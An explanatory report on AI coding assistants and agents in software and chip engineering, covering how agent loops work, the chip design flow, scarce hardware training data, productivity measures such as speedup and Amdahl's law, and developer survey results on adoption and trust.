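# AI assistants in software and chip engineering: use, productivity and the training of later models

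## What the tools are and the work they enter

An AI assistant in engineering is any AI tool that an engineer uses at work, whether it completes a line of code, answers a question or carries out a whole task. Nearly all current assistants run on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text, including source code, and then produce new text piece by piece. Software engineers use assistants to write and repair programs, and chip engineers use them to work on code that describes a circuit before a factory makes it. The tools have changed a great deal since 2021, so results for one kind may not apply to the next.

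### From completing lines to carrying out tasks

GitHub Copilot was the first AI coding assistant to reach a wide public. GitHub, the website where most open-source developers keep their code, released a preview in June 2021. Copilot worked inside the code editor, "suggesting whole lines or entire functions" (GitHub, 2021) as the programmer typed, and the programmer could accept a suggestion or keep typing. A year later GitHub put it on general sale for $10 a month (GitHub, 2022). Copilot ran on Codex, a model that OpenAI made by training its general-purpose GPT-3 further on public code. Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, while GPT-3 solved almost none, as Rajabi, Yang and Patnaik recall in *VeriLadder* (2026), a paper on training data for chip-design models.

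Chat came next, with the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. A developer could now describe a fault in plain words, paste in an error message, ask for a repair and then dispute the answer. But without tools a model can only respond with text, according to *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's guide to its coding tool. So the developer had to copy code into the chat window, copy the answer out, run it and report what had gone wrong.

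A coding agent can read files, edit code and run tests itself. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a language model "running in a loop with tool access" in pursuit of a given goal. Anthropic released Claude Code as a preview in February 2025 (*Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*). OpenAI followed in April with an agent for the developer's own machine and in May with one that works in the cloud on a copy of the developer's code, usually for 1 to 30 minutes a task (*Introducing Codex*, 2025). OpenAI called both of them Codex. Visual Studio Magazine's *The Return of Codex AI — as an Agent* (2025) pointed out that this was also the name of the old model behind Copilot, so "Codex" refers to different things in papers from 2022 and 2026.

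Users of Cursor, a code editor, have shifted from code completion to agents. In March 2025 it had about 2.5 users of Tab, its completion feature, for every user of its agent, but by early 2026 agent users outnumbered Tab users two to one. These figures come from *The third era of AI software development* by Truell, who co-founded the company. His history of the tools leaves out chat and separates agents that a developer steers live from those that work alone for hours on their own cloud machines. He expects the cloud agents to do the vast majority of development work within a year. He made this forecast the day after Cursor launched its cloud agents, so it is partly a sales pitch.

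Product names are now a poor guide to what the tools do. In *Cursor vs Claude Code vs Codex*, Van der Lee (2026) describes moving from ChatGPT conversations to Codex in the cloud, then to Cursor, then to Claude Code in a terminal, and back to Cursor. He notes that these agents once differed in where they ran but now overlap. Copilot also has an agent, so a developer who tells a survey "I use Copilot" could mean more than the code completion that answer referred to in 2022.

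### One bug fix, step by step

Anthropic's documentation for developers gives an example of a request that a developer might type: "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". A test is a small piece of code that runs part of a program and compares the result with the correct one. The file auth.ts presumably handles logins for a web application.

A language model and a harness handle the request together. The model only produces text. The harness is an ordinary program that supplies the model's input and carries out the actions it requests. The harness first sends the model the developer's sentence, some standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model's first output is a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and what to do with it. In this case, the call is to run the test command. The harness runs it and returns the result, which shows three failures. The model then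 outputs calls to read the login code and its tests, and the harness returns the contents of both files. The model's third output contains an edit to the login code and a call to rerun the tests, and all three now pass. The fourth output is a sentence reporting the fix, with no tool call, so the loop ends.

The model keeps no memory between passes, so the harness sends it the whole record each time, with the newest result at the end, as Bolin (2026) explains for OpenAI's agent in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. Every file and test log lengthens the record, which has to fit into the context window, the most text that a model can handle at once. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls on one request. When the record nears the limit, the harness replaces the older part with a summary. Anthropic warns that this may lose detailed instructions from early in the conversation, which is one reason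 long tasks are harder than a fix like this one.

The loop stops when the model produces a message without a tool call. No person has looked at the work yet, and three passing tests show only that the code does what those tests check. The last step is therefore for the developer to review the changed lines and keep, correct or discard them. When OpenAI launched its cloud agent, it told users that it was still essential to review all agent-written code by hand before using it.

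Developers can set how closely they supervise an agent. Robbes and colleagues describe a range from approving every action to letting the agent start from a bug report and return a finished proposal. In manual mode, Claude Code asks for approval before each file edit and command. Recent versions start in an automatic mode, in which a second model, called a classifier, reviews most actions and blocks those it classifies as risky. Two people who both "use an agent" may therefore give it very different amounts of attention, and a study that counts hours saved has to account for that. Sources also define "turn" differently. Anthropic's documentation counts each pass through the loop as a turn, so the login fix takes four, whereas Bolin uses the word for everything between the user's message and the final reply.

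### How a team makes software

Fixing a bug is a small part of a longer process. Software starts from a specification, a statement of what the program should do. This can be a long document, but it is often a few lines in an issue, which is a request or bug report on the team's shared list. A developer writes the code, ideally with tests, and saves the work in commits, each a recorded set of changes with a short description. The developer then opens a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can read line by line before the team accepts it. Automatic checks usually run the tests again. A reviewer asks questions, requests changes and eventually approves or rejects the proposal. The team merges approved code into the shared codebase and eventually releases it to users. For a website, the release may take minutes.

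Completion tools help with only one part of this process, typing the code, while agents can take part in nearly all of it. On GitHub, a team can assign an issue to an agent's account much as it would to a colleague, and the agent can write the code and tests, commit them and open the pull request. Many agents also list themselves as co-authors of a commit, though users can turn this off. Because agents take part in so many steps, their effect is harder to predict than that of completion tools. If code arrives faster but reviewers read at the same pace, changes may wait longer for review, and agents may benefit individual developers without benefiting the team.

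### How a team makes a chip

Like software development, chip design involves a specification, code and tests, but a factory must then make the chip. In *The EDA Primer*, Wong, Patel and Kundojjala (2026) count thirteen stages between the first plan and volume production, spread over several years. Chip engineers work with electronic design automation (EDA) software, a market dominated by Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens.

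The specification sets goals for speed, power use and silicon area, and architects divide the chip into blocks. Engineers then write the RTL (register-transfer level) code, usually in Verilog or its extension SystemVerilog. RTL looks like a program, but it describes hardware rather than listing steps for the finished chip to run. It specifies which values move between registers (the chip's small memory cells) at each tick of the chip's clock, and what logic changes them on the way. A counter, for instance, is a register with a reset value and a rule that adds one at every tick. Wong and colleagues estimate that only 20% to 30% of the RTL in most modern systems-on-chip (whole systems on one piece of silicon) is custom logic, and that the rest is reused from earlier designs or licensed from other firms.

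The next stage is functional verification, which checks before manufacture that the design does what its specification says. Engineers mostly do this by simulation. They write a testbench, code that feeds inputs to a simulated chip and compares the outputs with those of a reference model, and let a tool generate millions of random inputs within legal limits. They also use formal verification, in which a tool either proves mathematically that a property holds for every possible input or returns a counterexample. Verification took roughly half of project time in Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), a survey of 604 engineers; the 70% figure that Wong and colleagues also cite is at the upper end. In Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026), 82.8% of the same participants reported using AI in verification beyond pilot projects, though only 9.0% called it broadly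 integrated.

The agent loop works less well here than in software. The login tests above would finish in seconds, and the model could try again, but running a full set of simulations for a complex chip can use thousands of processor core-hours. An agent can still work quickly on one small block, where the simulation is short, but it cannot simulate the whole chip again after every edit.

When the team is satisfied with the RTL, it freezes the code. A synthesis tool translates the code into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. Physical layout gives each gate a place on the silicon and routes the wires. Distances matter at this stage because signals take time to travel. If the slowest path needs 0.2 nanoseconds, the clock cannot run faster than 5 gigahertz, and engineers may have to return to the RTL to fix a path that is too slow. After the last checks comes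 tapeout, the handover of the finished layout to the foundry, the factory that makes the chips. Manufacture takes three to four months, and engineers cannot test a real chip until it is finished.

### What a late mistake costs

A software team that finds a bug after release writes a fix, reviews it and ships it. Bugs are more serious in some software, such as the code in a pacemaker or a spacecraft, but in most programs they lead to some extra work and some embarrassment.

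Firmware can sometimes work around a fault in a finished chip, but changing the circuit itself requires new masks. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, compares a mask set to a group of stencils that hold one chip's design. A set cost hundreds of thousands of dollars for the older 90 to 45 nanometre processes. The price passed $1 million at 28 nanometres and $10 million at 7, and approached $40 million at 3. The company must also wait for the factory again. Engineers call this extra round a respin, and Wong and colleagues say it takes months, in a market where a three-month delay to an AI chip can cost billions of dollars. Faults discovered after sale are worse still. Liu, Lu and colleagues recount in *LLM-Assisted Circuit Verification* that a division error in Intel's Pentium processor, which became public in 1994, reportedly cost the company around $475 million.

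Respins are common. Siemens EDA found that only 5% of the participants in its 2026 survey who worked on custom chips said their first silicon was good enough for production, down from 14.4% in 2024. The exact figure is uncertain because it represents about 16 of 320 such participants, many of them from teams that build processors and AI accelerators, which are among the hardest chips to get right. Siemens also sells verification tools. Logic errors remain a major cause of respins, but participants also blamed firmware, power, timing and security. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* adds that every block can pass its own checks and the product can still fail when the blocks are combined with firmware and run a real workload. An assistant that writes RTL faster therefore helps only to the extent that the resulting design passes these checks and works in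 the finished product.

### Why chip code is scarce and secret

Language models write good Python partly because the public internet has so much of it. *ML For Hardware Design Interpretability* (2025) reports 155 million Java files on GitHub, 104 million in C++ and 95.4 million in Python, against 1.2 million in Verilog and 465,000 in SystemVerilog. There are about 57 Python files for every file in the two chip languages combined. Public chip code is scarce because a company that publishes its RTL gives away the design it means to sell, so the best code stays inside the firms that wrote it.

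*OpenRTLSet* (2026), which its makers call the largest fully open collection, contains about 131,000 Verilog modules with descriptions. Far fewer public examples come with a testbench to check them. *RTLSeek* (2026) puts the number at about a thousand and says many more are unlikely soon. This shortage matters as much as the shortage of code, because reinforcement learning trains a model to raise a score, and without a testbench there are no test results to score. OpenAI used this method to train the model behind its 2025 agent, on real coding tasks where the model could run tests until they passed.

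A model can also write the missing examples. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, wrote both the instructions and the code in RTLCoder, a public dataset of some 27,000 pairs. Rajabi and colleagues put 26,076 of its designs through a synthesis tool, and only 15,656, or 60%, became a circuit with at least one gate. For the 14,385 designs fit for further checks, they gave a second model only the written instruction, and it built an equivalent circuit in 26.1% of cases. That share rose to 78.2% after a separate language model rewrote the instructions more precisely, so most of the failures came from the original instructions rather than the second model.

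Chip companies can train models on their own archives. Nvidia trained its ChipNeMo family of models on 24 billion tokens (word fragments) of private chip-design data. Outsiders cannot inspect such data and can seldom see what engineers produce with these models, so there is less public evidence on chip work than on software, and more of it comes from the companies themselves.

### What the evidence has to answer

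Researchers study who uses these tools and for which tasks, how the tools change the speed, amount and quality of the work produced, and how they help build their successors.

This report covers the training of later models because the companies that sell coding agents also use them to build models. When Anthropic launched Claude Code, it told users that they would get the same tools its staff use to build and improve Claude, and that it wanted to learn from their use how to improve future models. An assistant can therefore shape a later model by helping engineers build it and through the record of how people use the assistant. Another route is AI feedback, in which one model's judgments of another's output become part of the training.

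## Ways of measuring productivity and what each misses

Productivity is the value of what people produce divided by the time or money they put in. The value of a code change is hard to observe, so researchers usually measure proxies such as hours, lines of code or releases, and the choice of proxy can greatly change the result. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, compared GitHub developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers a year earlier. They estimated that adopting every generation of tools, from code completion to cloud agents, multiplied lines of code by 17.3, commits by 2.8 and releases by 1.3.

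### Time per task

Speedup is the time a task takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI, so a speedup above 1 means AI saves time. Many studies instead give the percentage change in time, which is easy to misread. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that tasks took 19% longer with AI in one experiment, which is a speedup of 1/1.19 = 0.84. In a later experiment, tasks took 18% less time with AI for some of the developers, which is a speedup of 1/0.82 = 1.22.

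If work takes 19% more time, output per hour falls by 16%, and if it takes 18% less time, output per hour rises by 22%. Demirer and colleagues confuse the two measures when they describe METR's first result, a 19% increase in time, as a 19% fall in productivity. The difference between the measures widens as the time savings grow. Cutting the time by 50% doubles the speed, and cutting it by 90% makes the work ten times as fast.

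Task time is a good measure of what a tool does for one person on one defined job, but it can also fall because the work gets worse or because some of it moves to a colleague. Some developers in METR's later experiment said that the quality of their code, or the number of tests they wrote, depended on whether they could use AI. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) points out that a developer may appear faster while creating extra review and maintenance for others. If only the developer's own time is measured, this counts as a gain.

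### From one task to a working week

Amdahl's law calculates how much speeding up one part of a process speeds up the whole. The computer engineer Gene Amdahl formulated it in 1967 for computer systems. In *Amdahl's law and agentic coding*, the blogger evnm applies it to a recipe with 15 minutes of chopping and 45 of roasting. Pre-cut vegetables reduce the chopping to one minute, but dinner takes 46 minutes instead of 60, which is only 1.3 times as fast.

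Suppose that coding takes up 40% of an engineer's week and becomes three times faster. The speedup for the whole week is 1/(0.6 + 0.4/3) = 1.36. In a 40-hour week, 16 hours of coding shrink to 5.3 and the other 24 hours stay the same. Even if coding took no time, the speedup would be only 1/0.6 = 1.67. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly puts writing code at only about 20% of a developer's job, which lowers the maximum speedup to 1.25. (The article calls this a 20% speedup, the same slip as before.) In DX's *Why aren't AI productivity gains higher?*, the most common explanation developers gave for modest gains was that coding is a small share of their work.

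The calculation assumes that the rest of the week takes the same time, but it could get shorter or longer. Agents can also help with testing and review, in which case AI speeds up more than 40% of the week. But more code needs more review, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that human review became a bottleneck as the company produced more code. If extra review stretched the other 24 hours to 27, the speedup in the example would fall from 1.36 to 1.24.

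When AI speeds up one task, the total speedup depends on whether it is calculated from how people divided their time before AI or how they divide it now. METR (2026) gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours coding with an agent, at four times the normal speed, and four hours in meetings. The same work would have taken 16 + 4 = 20 hours without AI, so METR puts the total speedup at 2.5. But if the researcher had split an eight-hour day evenly between coding and meetings before AI, that day's work would now take 1 + 4 = 5 hours, a speedup of 1.6.

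### Counting commits, pull requests and lines

Commits, pull requests and lines of code are popular measures of activity because GitHub and similar services record them automatically. A higher count may mean more finished work, or that the code is wordier, or that someone split one change into five pull requests. It may even mean that developers are working long hours to get around bad systems, as Forsgren, Storey and colleagues warned in *The SPACE of Developer Productivity* (2021). The counts also miss time spent helping a colleague think through a problem.

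Agents have made these counts even harder to interpret. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* describes an organisation whose AI-generated code grew from about 4 million lines a year to a projected 15 million a month, 45 times the earlier rate. An interviewee there could not put a value in pounds on the increase. Anthropic calls the growth in its own lines of code per engineer "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

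Counting pull requests ignores differences in their size, complexity and review effort. *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (Raida and Hou, 2026) acknowledged these differences but defined a project's productivity as the number of agents' pull requests per human participant. By this measure, forty pull requests that each correct a spelling mistake count for more than one that adds a payment system. Rejected work also raised the score, because the total included pull requests that projects had closed without merging.

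Forsgren and colleagues at GitHub, Microsoft and the University of Victoria proposed the SPACE framework as an alternative to measuring productivity with a single number. The letters stand for satisfaction and well-being, performance, activity, communication and collaboration, and efficiency and flow. Performance here means outcomes, such as reliable software that customers use. The framework recommends choosing measures from at least three of the five dimensions, including at least one based on people's reports of their own experience. A team that already counts commits learns little by also counting pull requests, since both measure activity. It would learn more by tracking how long pull requests take to merge and asking developers how productive they feel. Ideally, the measures can conflict, so that people notice if a team improves one at the expense of the rest. SPACE has no formula for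 combining them, so it cannot show whether AI raised productivity by 10% or 50%.

SPACE's six authors met in 2026 to look back on the framework, as one of them describes in DX's *Five years later*. They thought the five dimensions had held up, and one remarked that people were returning to lines of code and pull requests as measures, as if nobody knew their faults. In an update, they would pay more attention to trust and to whether developers still understand code that AI wrote.

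### The share of code written by AI

Companies like to publish the share of their code that AI writes. It shows how much engineers use the tools in daily work, but its meaning depends on the formula. In *AI in software engineering at Google*, Chandra and Tabachnyk (2024) reported a share of 50%. They divided the characters that engineers accepted from AI suggestions by the total of accepted and hand-typed characters, leaving out pasted text. An engineer who types 1,000 characters and accepts 1,000 would also score 50%. If she accepts another 3,000 for a script that she runs once and deletes, her share rises to 80%, although she typed the same amount and shipped the same code.

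Google's chief executive has put the AI-generated share of the company's new code at 25% in 2024, 50% in the fall of 2025 and 75% in April 2026, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026). Another Google figure for 2024 differs from his by a factor of two, presumably because the two figures count different things.

Anthropic's figures also depend on which code is counted. The company attributes more than 80% of the lines it merges to its model Claude, while its leaders' public estimates of 90% or more include scripts and experimental code. The gap was larger around October 2025, when Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated that AI wrote about half of the merged lines but probably closer to 90% of all code that was at all useful, including single-use scripts.

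No known rule converts the share of code written by AI into a speedup. When AI was generating 30% of Google's new code, the company estimated that AI had raised engineering velocity by 10%. Redwood Research guessed that even a 90% share would make engineers less than twice as productive, because AI lets them produce large amounts of code with very little value.

### Delivery measures

The research programme DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment) has studied how teams deliver software since 2014. It uses five measures, defined in Harvey's *DORA's software delivery performance metrics*. Three describe throughput. Change lead time runs from the commit until the change is live, deployment frequency is how often a team puts changes live, and failed deployment recovery time is how long a team takes to recover from a failed deployment. The other two describe instability. The change fail rate is the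 share of deployments that need immediate repair, and the deployment rework rate is the share that are unplanned and follow from an incident. Older studies use only four measures, since DORA added the rework rate in 2024. Their recovery times are also not comparable with recent ones. *A history of DORA's software delivery metrics* (Harvey, 2026) explains that until 2023 the definition did not separate failures caused by a software change from events such as a power cut at a data centre.

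The software consultancy Thoughtworks recommends these measures as a check on AI tools. It argues that faster coding has not improved outcomes if lead times do not fall and deployments do not become more frequent. Lead time is poorly suited to this purpose because it is measured from the commit. If an agent cuts the time to write a change from two days to an hour, the lead time stays the same. The gain might still appear in deployment frequency, but a team can raise that by dividing the same work into smaller releases. It can also lower its failure rate by shipping more trivial changes. Harvey warns that teams are likely to game the measures if managers turn them into targets, a problem known as Goodhart's law. *AI-driven Software Development* (2026) proposes also measuring the cost of each agent task and how often humans make corrections.

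Software delivery measures are of little use to chip teams. A chip project may reach tapeout only once or twice, so deployment frequency would be meaningless and a failure rate would be based on almost no data.

### Asking the engineers

Engineers can report benefits that logs don't record, such as less drudgery or a quicker grasp of unfamiliar code. But to estimate the size of the gain, they have to imagine doing their work without AI, which few people can do accurately.

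METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026 and asked separately about speed and value. For speed, it asked how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI. Its questions about value included how many months they would have needed to deliver equally valuable work, and how many copies of themselves, without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. The median answer was 3 times for speed but between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on the wording.

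These answers may still be too high. METR's own staff gave lower value estimates than any other group, perhaps because they knew that developers in its first experiment had overestimated the effect of AI on their time by about 40 percentage points. METR also examined seven people who reported at least tenfold gains on two or more value questions. It could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

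Some surveys ask for hours saved per week instead. DX's *State of AI Impact in Engineering* (2026) reports an average of 4.72 hours for daily users in the first quarter of 2026. DX, which sells software for measuring developer productivity, acknowledges that this measure is weak because an engineer who saves five hours and spends them in extra meetings has produced no net value.

### Value to users

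The value of software to its users is closest to what productivity is supposed to mean. Researchers estimate it from sales, downloads, ratings or continued use. Demirer and colleagues examined four large app marketplaces and found more new apps overall since mid-2025, but no rise in the total use of new apps during their first three months. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need longer to find them, and the data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

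Sales and ratings are slow measures, and it is hard to connect them to particular engineers. Sales can rise because of an advertising campaign or a rival's collapse, even if the engineers are no more productive. Software that a company writes only for itself has no sales or ratings. Some teams in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* relied instead on signs such as lower staff turnover and what one participant called the "swimming-pool metric", meaning whether employees had more time for life outside work, such as a swim in the company pool.

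### Several tasks at once

Hours per task is a sensible measure when a developer does one task at a time, but it becomes ambiguous when she runs several agents at once. Suppose she starts three agents together, moves between them and accepts all three results an hour later. Each task would have taken her an hour by hand. Her speedup is 1 if she records the time from start to finish for each task, which adds up to three hours, and 3 if she records only the hour she worked. Developers in METR's later experiment said they found it hard to report their time because they often worked on something unrelated while an agent ran.

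METR analyzed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its technical staff. To avoid counting the same time more than once when several agents ran in parallel, it divided the day into ten-minute windows and counted each window in which the person typed a message only once. A language model then estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the same successful work without AI. The estimated time savings per person ranged from about 1.5x to 13x. The person with the highest figure had at least 2.3 main agents running on average, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52.

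METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound on the productivity gain. The model usually gave longer estimates than people did, and the transcripts leave out work that staff did without Claude Code. The windows may also undercount human effort, since someone could read an agent's changes for 15 minutes without typing a message.

### Tasks that people would have skipped

When AI makes some tasks faster, people do more of them. Because of this task substitution, the time AI saves can differ from the value it adds. A note by METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends eight hours a day writing four documents and four pull requests, each of which takes an hour. AI halves the time for a pull request but doesn't speed up documents. She still spends four hours on each kind of work, so she now finishes four documents and eight pull requests.

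With AI, her old day's work would take 6 hours, a speedup of 8/6 = 1.33. Her new day's work would have taken 12 hours without AI, a speedup of 12/8 = 1.5. Under METR's assumptions, the gain in value lies between the two and depends on how well extra pull requests substitute for documents. If value is the square root of documents times pull requests, it rises from 4 to 5.66, a factor of 1.41.

The range is wider when AI saves more time. If a pull request that took five hours now takes one, the speedup is 1.67x on the old tasks and 3x on the new ones, while value rises by a factor of 2.24.

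METR calls a job that someone takes on only because AI has made it quick a "Cadillac task". Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) show in *Formal Uplift* that there is no limit to how much the time saved on such tasks can overstate the value gained. One of them started building personal apps once Claude Code could produce a working app in one attempt. Each app took minutes instead of months, but he had never considered such apps worth months of his time. In METR's transcript study, one staff member reviewed eight pull requests and judged that 3.5 of them were work they would not have done without AI. That work made up about 47% of the estimated time without AI.

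METR's ordering puts value between the two speedups, which assumes that people choose their tasks well and know how much AI helps with each. Engineers who overrate an agent may give it work it does badly, and could then gain less on their new tasks than they would have on the old ones. The choice of tasks also makes studies hard to compare. Transcripts cover only work that people chose to do with AI, while METR thinks the tasks in its experiments probably fell somewhere between the old mix and the new. The two methods could therefore produce different speedups for the same engineers even if both measured time perfectly.

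## Surveys of software and chip engineers

Surveys measure time saved poorly, but they are the main source on how many engineers use AI, which tasks they give it and how much they trust it. Most large surveys are opt-in, so anyone who sees the invitation can answer. The organisers have also changed their questions as the tools changed, so percentages that look like a trend may measure different things.

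### How many developers use AI

Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, has surveyed developers every year since 2011 and began asking about AI in 2023. The share of respondents who used AI tools rose from 44% that year to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025, according to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026).

Stack Overflow's 2025 survey received more than 49,000 responses from 177 countries, according to the company's announcement, *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025). About a third of respondents did not answer the question "Do you currently use AI tools in your development process?" Of the 33,662 who did, 47% used AI tools daily, 18% weekly and 14% monthly or less often. The headline figure of 84% in *Developer Survey 2025* (2025) also includes the 5% who did not yet use AI tools but planned to.

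Daily use has probably grown since then. In February 2026, 58% of respondents to a shorter survey used AI at work every day, according to Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted*. That survey, which Stack Overflow designed with OpenAI, was mainly about how developers learn and had fewer than 900 respondents, who may differ from those of the annual survey. Early-career developers were more likely to use AI daily (68%) than experienced ones (56%). The 2025 annual survey found a similar gap.

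Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) drew 30,903 responses, but it can't be used to measure how much AI use has grown, because the company changed the question. It used to ask about AI tools in the "development process", but now asks which kinds of AI tools respondents use in their role at work, according to Our World in Data's notes to *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026). The new question counts developers who use a chatbot only to draft emails and may miss those who use an agent only for hobby projects. Ardan Labs, a training firm for programmers, reports in *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026) that 83% of respondents use at least one AI tool.

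The new figure for daily use also has a different base. In *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), Stack Overflow reports that 73% of people who use coding assistants or agents use them daily. The 47% from 2025 was a share of everyone who answered, including people who used no AI. Even if all the 83% used a coding assistant or agent, daily users would make up only about 61% of respondents. On its results page, Stack Overflow also reports that 80% of respondents use AI for at least an hour a day, but the breakdown behind this number seems to cover only daily users.

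Two other large surveys found higher use. Google Cloud's DORA programme surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals for its *2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025). ADTmag's *AI has the New Baseline* (2025) reports that 90% of them used AI at work, for a median of two hours a day. JetBrains, which makes code editors and sells its own coding agent, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026. Its *AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that 90% used agents at work at least weekly and 68% daily.

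The JetBrains result is hard to reconcile with a Stack Overflow survey of 1,100 people in late April 2026, described in *Agents on a leash* (2026). Only 50% used agents at least weekly, up from 23% in 2025, and 21% used no AI-assisted technology. A few months of growth are unlikely to explain the whole difference. The students and executives in Stack Overflow's sample don't explain it either, because weekly use was just 51% among its full-stack developers, who build both an application's interface and the systems behind it.

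Part of the difference may come from how the surveys define an agent. Stack Overflow's 2025 question defined agents as software that works with "minimal to no direct human intervention". A developer who approves every edit that Claude Code makes could reasonably have answered no, whereas JetBrains counts any local or cloud agent. The samples must differ too, since the two organisations' surveys give different pictures of which products are popular. JetBrains found almost twice as many users of Claude Code (39%) as of GitHub Copilot (21%), while the shares among users of coding agents in Stack Overflow's 2026 annual survey were closer, at 66% and 59%.

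### Trust in the output

In 2025 Stack Overflow asked developers how much they trusted the accuracy of AI output. About 33% trusted it, including only 3% who trusted it highly, while 46% distrusted it. Developers with more than ten years' experience were the most wary, and 21% of them chose "highly distrust". The distrust may stem from frustrations that respondents reported in a separate question. Two-thirds cited AI solutions that were "almost right, but not quite", and 45% said that debugging AI-generated code took more time.

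DORA's survey results from the same year were less negative. *How are developers using AI?* (Salva, 2025) reports that 24% of respondents trusted AI "a great deal" or "a lot" and 30% trusted it "a little" or "not at all", which leaves nearly half in between. DORA's scale measures amounts of trust and has no option for active distrust, so someone with mild doubts could choose the middle on DORA's scale and "somewhat distrust" on Stack Overflow's.

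Stack Overflow then announced a dramatic recovery: 87% of respondents had some trust in AI output in 2026, compared with 31% a year earlier. Most of this increase could come from the new wording. The company replaced the old scale with statements about when people trust AI, and the 14,304 people who answered chose as follows:

| Answer in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| Trust it when the output is easy to verify | 48.0% |
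| Trust it for many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
| Trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| Do not trust it for most tasks | 12.3% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI | 0.5% |

The 87% combines all four answers that begin with "trust". A developer who tests everything an AI writes could have chosen "somewhat distrust" in 2025 and the top row of this table in 2026 without changing her views or habits. The more useful result is that about one developer in fifteen trusts AI with important decisions, while almost half trust it only if they can check its work.

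Concerns about AI agents appear to have eased between Stack Overflow's 2025 survey and its April 2026 survey. The share of respondents who strongly agreed that they were concerned about accuracy fell from 57% to 47%, and the share for security fell from 56% to 44%. The April sample was much smaller and included a higher proportion of people who already used agents, which could account for some of the change. People who use AI more tend to trust it more. In 2025, 49% of daily users trusted it, compared with 30% of weekly users. Experience with the tools may build trust, but people who already trust them also have more reason to use them every day.

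### Tasks that developers hand over and keep

Developers mostly use AI on code they already understand. According to Stack Overflow, 67% of respondents to the 2026 annual survey used it to generate code in familiar areas and 61% used it for debugging, but only 20% used it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems that customers depend on. Ardan Labs gives slightly higher figures for code generation and debugging. It also reports that 59% asked AI simple technical questions, 58% used it to write or improve tests, and 50% used it to understand an unfamiliar codebase.

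Ardan Labs suggests that the quality of feedback explains the pattern. A developer can compile generated code and run the tests, and she is more likely to spot a mistake in a part of the program she knows, but she has no such test for a message to a colleague. About 75% of respondents rated AI useful for implementing features but 35% for communication, and 46% neither used it for communication nor planned to. With production systems, the difficulty is presumably the harm an error can do, since customers may notice it before the developer does.

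Reluctance to use AI on live systems was already clear in 2025, though Stack Overflow overstated it. The company reported that 76% of developers did not plan to use AI for deployment and monitoring, but it counted only people who had ruled out AI for at least one task on the list. Among everyone who answered about deployment and monitoring, the share was about 65%. By the same calculation, about half did not plan to use AI for committing and reviewing code, and about a quarter did not plan to use it for writing code.

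Most developers also limit what agents do on their own. In the April 2026 survey, Stack Overflow found that 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot, and 60% blocked them from making system changes without approval. About 69% worked with a single agent, while 17% used several specialised agents and 16% used agents whose work overlapped or was coordinated. Of those with specialised agents, 85% used them daily, compared with 54% of those with a single agent.

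### Reported effects on people and teams

Most users believe that AI makes them more productive. In DORA's 2025 survey, 80% of respondents reported higher productivity and nearly 60% reported better code. In Stack Overflow's survey that year, 69% of agent users said agents had increased their productivity, but only 38% said agents had improved the quality of their code and 17% said they had improved collaboration in their team.

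The same survey asked developers whether AI had changed how they complete their work. Stack Overflow's summary reports that 52% felt a positive effect on their productivity, but a developer who now spends time repairing bad AI code could also have answered yes.

In a survey by Atlassian, which makes project-management software, the share of developers who reported saving ten or more hours a week with AI fell from 68% to 26% in a year, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026). The tools improved over that period, so they are unlikely to have become so much less useful. Developers may have forgotten how long the work used to take, or may now subtract the time they spend correcting AI output. Atlassian may also have reached different people. Because the share fell so far while the tools improved, it is not a reliable guide to how much time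 they save. Only 28% of the respondents reported noticeably less friction in their work than before AI.

DORA also asked respondents about their own use of AI and their team's software delivery, and estimated how the two were related. In 2024, more AI use was associated with slower delivery. In 2025 it was associated with faster delivery, but still with more instability, meaning more failed changes and unplanned repairs. Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget that the improvement was clear but not huge. He said DORA had changed its method and now measured effects in standard deviations, which compare a difference with the normal spread among respondents. Managers cannot use such a result to work out how many days AI will save, and the change of method makes it uncertain how much of the turnaround was real.

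Google Cloud (2025) interprets the findings to mean that AI amplifies a team's existing strengths and weaknesses. This is plausible because a team with reliable tests can accept AI-written code quickly and still catch most mistakes, while a team without them may release more mistakes. But a survey that measures each team once cannot establish this. Well-run teams may adopt AI earlier and use it more, in which case some of their good results would have occurred without it.

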